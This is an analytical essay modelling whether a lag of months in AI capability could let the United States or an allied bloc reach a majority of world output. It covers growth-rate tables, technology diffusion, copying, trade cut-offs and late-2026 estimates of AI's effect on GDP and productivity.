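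This argument treats countries that trade freely with each other as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with the rest of the world, it would lose to an economy three times its size. It would need more than half of world output to win. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and thinks a comparable rise could take the United States to about 70%.

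### How much growth has to fit into the lag

A simple model shows whether a lag of months could take a country from a quarter of world output to half. Suppose AI puts the leader on a path of fast, steady growth, and the rest of the world follows the same path L months later. The leader pulls ahead until the others start. After that, everyone grows at the same rate and the leader keeps this advantage:

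relative gain = leader's output now / leader's output L months ago

The rest of the world starts out three times as large, so the leader has to triple its output within the lag to draw level. If its output doubles every d months, then

2^(L/d) = 3, which gives L ≈ 1.58 × d

The table shows the leader's share of world output once both sides are growing at the same rate.

| Growth of output | Share with a 4-month lag | Share with an 8-month lag | Lag needed for half |
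|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 25.2% | 25.3% | 44 years |
| 10% a year | 26% | 26% | 11.5 years |
| 30% a year | 27% | 28% | 4.2 years |
| Doubling every year | 30% | 35% | 19 months |
| Doubling every 5 months | 37% | 50% | 8 months |
| Doubling every 2.5 months | 50% | 75% | 4 months |

Davidson estimates that physical capital, such as factories and machines, would double about once a year soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do nearly all the work people do. If output grew at the same pace, lags of four to eight months would raise the American share to 30–35%, an enormous gain by historical standards but far short of half.

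The gain also lasts only as long as the fast growth does. The leader's advantage equals its growth over the last L months, so if growth fell back to 2.5% a year, the others would catch up within months and the leader's share would return to about 25%. Davidson expects something similar in the long run, when the leader reaches the limits of technology.

### When growth keeps accelerating

Steady growth gives the leader a fixed advantage, but accelerating growth gives it an increasing one. Suppose that output follows Davidson's type of curve and is proportional to 1/(T − t), where T is the date on which the formula would give infinite output. The others follow L months later, so the leader's relative gain is

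(T − t + L) / (T − t) = 1 + L/(T − t)

As T approaches, T − t shrinks and the gain rises, although the lag never changes.

| Time left until T | Time until output next doubles | Leader's share with a 4-month lag | Leader's share with an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12 months | 28% | 31% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 31% | 36% |
| 4 months | 2 months | 40% | 50% |
| 2 months | 1 month | 50% | 63% |
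| 1 month | 2 weeks | 63% | 75% |

The leader's share of output reaches half when the time left before T is half the lag. With a four-month lag, it would reach half two months before T but 99% only ten hours before, when output would take five hours to double. No real economy could follow the formula that far, since people or robots still have to build factories and power plants.

The value of a short lag therefore depends on how fast an economy can physically grow. If output came to double every month and kept doing so, a four-month lag would amount to four doublings, or a factor of 16, and the leader would hold 84%. To hold 99%, it would need to double its output about every 15 days. Davidson thinks the economy could plausibly double within weeks with the best possible technology, but nobody knows how long that technology would take to develop.

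AI capability might accelerate more easily than economic output, because improving software doesn't require new factories. In one of Bostrom's examples, human effort doubles an AI's ability every 18 months until the AI contributes as much as people do, after which growth becomes infinite in another 18 months. A rival four months behind would have 86% of the leader's ability when the leader entered this second phase. By the time the leader had improved a thousandfold, the rival would have 0.6% of the leader's ability.

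### From capability to output

The model treats a lag in capability as an equal lag in output, which is doubtful because foreign businesses can buy the leader's models as soon as they come out. Davidson gives the example of American AI systems telling workers in German factories how to build better robots. Germany's output would rise along with America's, and the robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. If a single American company controlled the best AI, it could charge nearly as much as the help was worth. If several companies competed, the German factories might keep most of the gain.

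Businesses also take a long time to make good use of a new model. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. The Harvard economist Jason Furman told the Chinese outlet Yicai that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to get large productivity gains from AI (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). He thinks the economy uses only a small part of what current models can do, so productivity could keep rising even if the models stopped improving.

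If he's right, much of the growth in the next few years will come from models that followers have already matched or soon will. A country whose firms reorganize two years sooner than its rival's would gain more from that than from having the best model four months earlier.

### Who follows, and how closely

The measured lags are for the fastest follower, and other countries may take much longer. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Britain took three more years, France 11 and China 15.

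Slow followers would help the leader, but a single fast follower would still limit its share of world output. Suppose the leader and a fast follower each start with a quarter of world output, the follower stays four months behind, and the rest of the world doesn't grow. If the leader's output doubles every year, it passes half of world output after a little over three years. But its share never exceeds 56%, because the fast follower ends up with the other 44%. A world in which few countries can keep up would therefore have two dominant economies.

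Open-weight models make it easier for the rest of the world to keep up, since any country with enough chips can run a model that one follower has published. In a later paper, Bostrom warned that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could intensify competition around advanced AI.

### The lag when AI does the research

The model also holds the lag constant, although AI is beginning to speed up the research itself. If everything on both sides ran twice as fast, the lag would halve and the leader's relative advantage would stay the same. An eight-month lag with output doubling every year gives the leader about 1.6 times the follower's output, and so does a four-month lag with output doubling every six months. Acceleration increases the leader's advantage only if the lag shrinks by a smaller proportion than the doubling time does.

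The lag has shown no clear trend since the frontier sped up in 2024. This is some evidence for keeping it constant in the model, an assumption that favors the leader. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade. An eight-month lag would then equal almost seven years of progress at the old pace.

Automated research could even lengthen the lag. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's article, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that leaks would stop because no human researchers would know the important secrets. Spies also couldn't join a company made up of AIs in a data center. Bostrom compares a follower that falls too far behind to a cyclist who has lost the shelter of the riders in front. The leader's methods might depend on tools and hardware the follower doesn't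 have.

Followers can use AI for research too, so the lag is likely to grow only if the leader's private models are much better than those its rivals can get. Training runs and chip supplies also limit both sides, and AI researchers can't quickly remove those limits.

### Selling the best models

A leader could try to lengthen the lag by withholding its models, but this does little for the national economy if domestic businesses can't use them either. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, most American companies had to wait too. To gain an economic lead, a country would have to make its best models widely available at home and keep them from foreigners.

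Davidson notes that blocking foreign sales would lower American output while raising America's share of future world output. A government seeking dominance might accept that, but an AI company would just lose customers, possibly to Chinese competitors. Anthropic's struggle to keep Chinese companies from distilling Claude suggests that wide availability at home also makes secrecy difficult.

### The case for a lasting lead

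A lasting lead is most plausible for a group of countries that act together. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they wouldn't need the lag to reach a majority. They restrict China's access to advanced chips and could also restrict its access to AI. For their lead to last, their growth would still have to accelerate as Davidson describes, with AI doing most of the research and few secrets leaking out.

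Under those conditions, even a lead of months might grow. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that a small lead could expand rapidly once one side automates AI research. That side could use its advantage to interfere with its rivals' AI projects and build an industrial and eventually a military lead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, uses historical analogies to argue that this doesn't require a sudden jump in capability.

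Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. If the leader's output then doubled every year, recovery would take 19 months, but if it doubled every week, recovery would take only 11 days. The leader might not have to stop trading, since the threat of doing so could win terms that preserved its lead.

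The leader would also need a way to keep its advantage once growth slowed. Davidson suggests it could claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that took most of the rest while it was ahead would stay ahead after everyone had the same technology. But he doesn't know whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources, especially if other countries anticipated the attempt.

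### The case against

The main reason to doubt this argument is that rivals could copy the leader's technology, an objection Davidson himself finds fairly convincing. He cites DeepSeek's reproduction of OpenAI's reasoning method and points out that rivals could also take apart any chips or robots they bought. Preventing copying would require a large, coordinated government effort against the interests of the country's own companies. Excluding friendly democracies would also conflict with American values, so he thinks an allied effort against authoritarian countries is more likely.

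Even an alliance might break up. If countries with 51% of world output could outgrow the other 49%, a majority within the alliance could later outgrow its partners in the same way. Members who foresaw this might refuse to take part. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome that fear.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues more generally that a small group with a new technology usually sells it, because the technology is worth more when more people use it. In his guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world on its own. By the same arithmetic, a company with Anthropic's $81 billion in annualized revenue would still need to become more than 100 times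 more productive.

Davidson thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which he estimates has about $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion, it could reach $512 trillion by doubling its capital every month for nine months. With a lead of only four months, it would have to double its capital every two weeks. He would bet against even monthly doubling soon after AGI, though he later came to think it more plausible if AI software improved explosively first.

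At the lags analysts have measured, the case against a country or alliance reaching half of world output is stronger than the case for it. For one country to get there, the economy would have to grow several times faster than Davidson expects soon after AGI, and the country would have to stop selling its best technology abroad. An alliance could get there without such fast growth, but it would have to restrict trade for years while its own companies competed for customers.

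### What AI had added to growth by late 2026

So far AI has changed American output only slightly. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the data center boom had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went to imports. Much of the demand created by the American lead has therefore raised output in the countries that make the equipment.

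If spending stayed at the level Furman expected by the end of 2026, its effect on GDP would reach only about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If spending kept growing by half a percent of GDP a year, the effect would be about 0.7%. If the boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point the next year and a quarter of a point the year after.

A lasting economic lead would have to come from higher productivity, which those estimates leave out. Furman sees signs of an improvement but calls them "debatable and not large." Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also find small effects so far and think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly has older causes. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that he saw no "AI miracle" in the data.

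Furman told Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to American productivity in total since 2019. He expects annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. If AI caused that whole increase and other countries got the same benefit four to eight months later, American output would be 0.3% to 0.7% higher than without the lead, or roughly $110 billion to $220 billion a year in an economy of about $34 trillion. The lead would raise the American share of world output by about a tenth of a percentage point.

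Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a higher scenario, in which AI adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. Spread evenly over four years, that gain would make an eight-month lead worth about 0.8% of GDP. A lag of months would give one country a dominant share of the world economy only in scenarios with explosive growth, which the brief treats as unlikely extremes.
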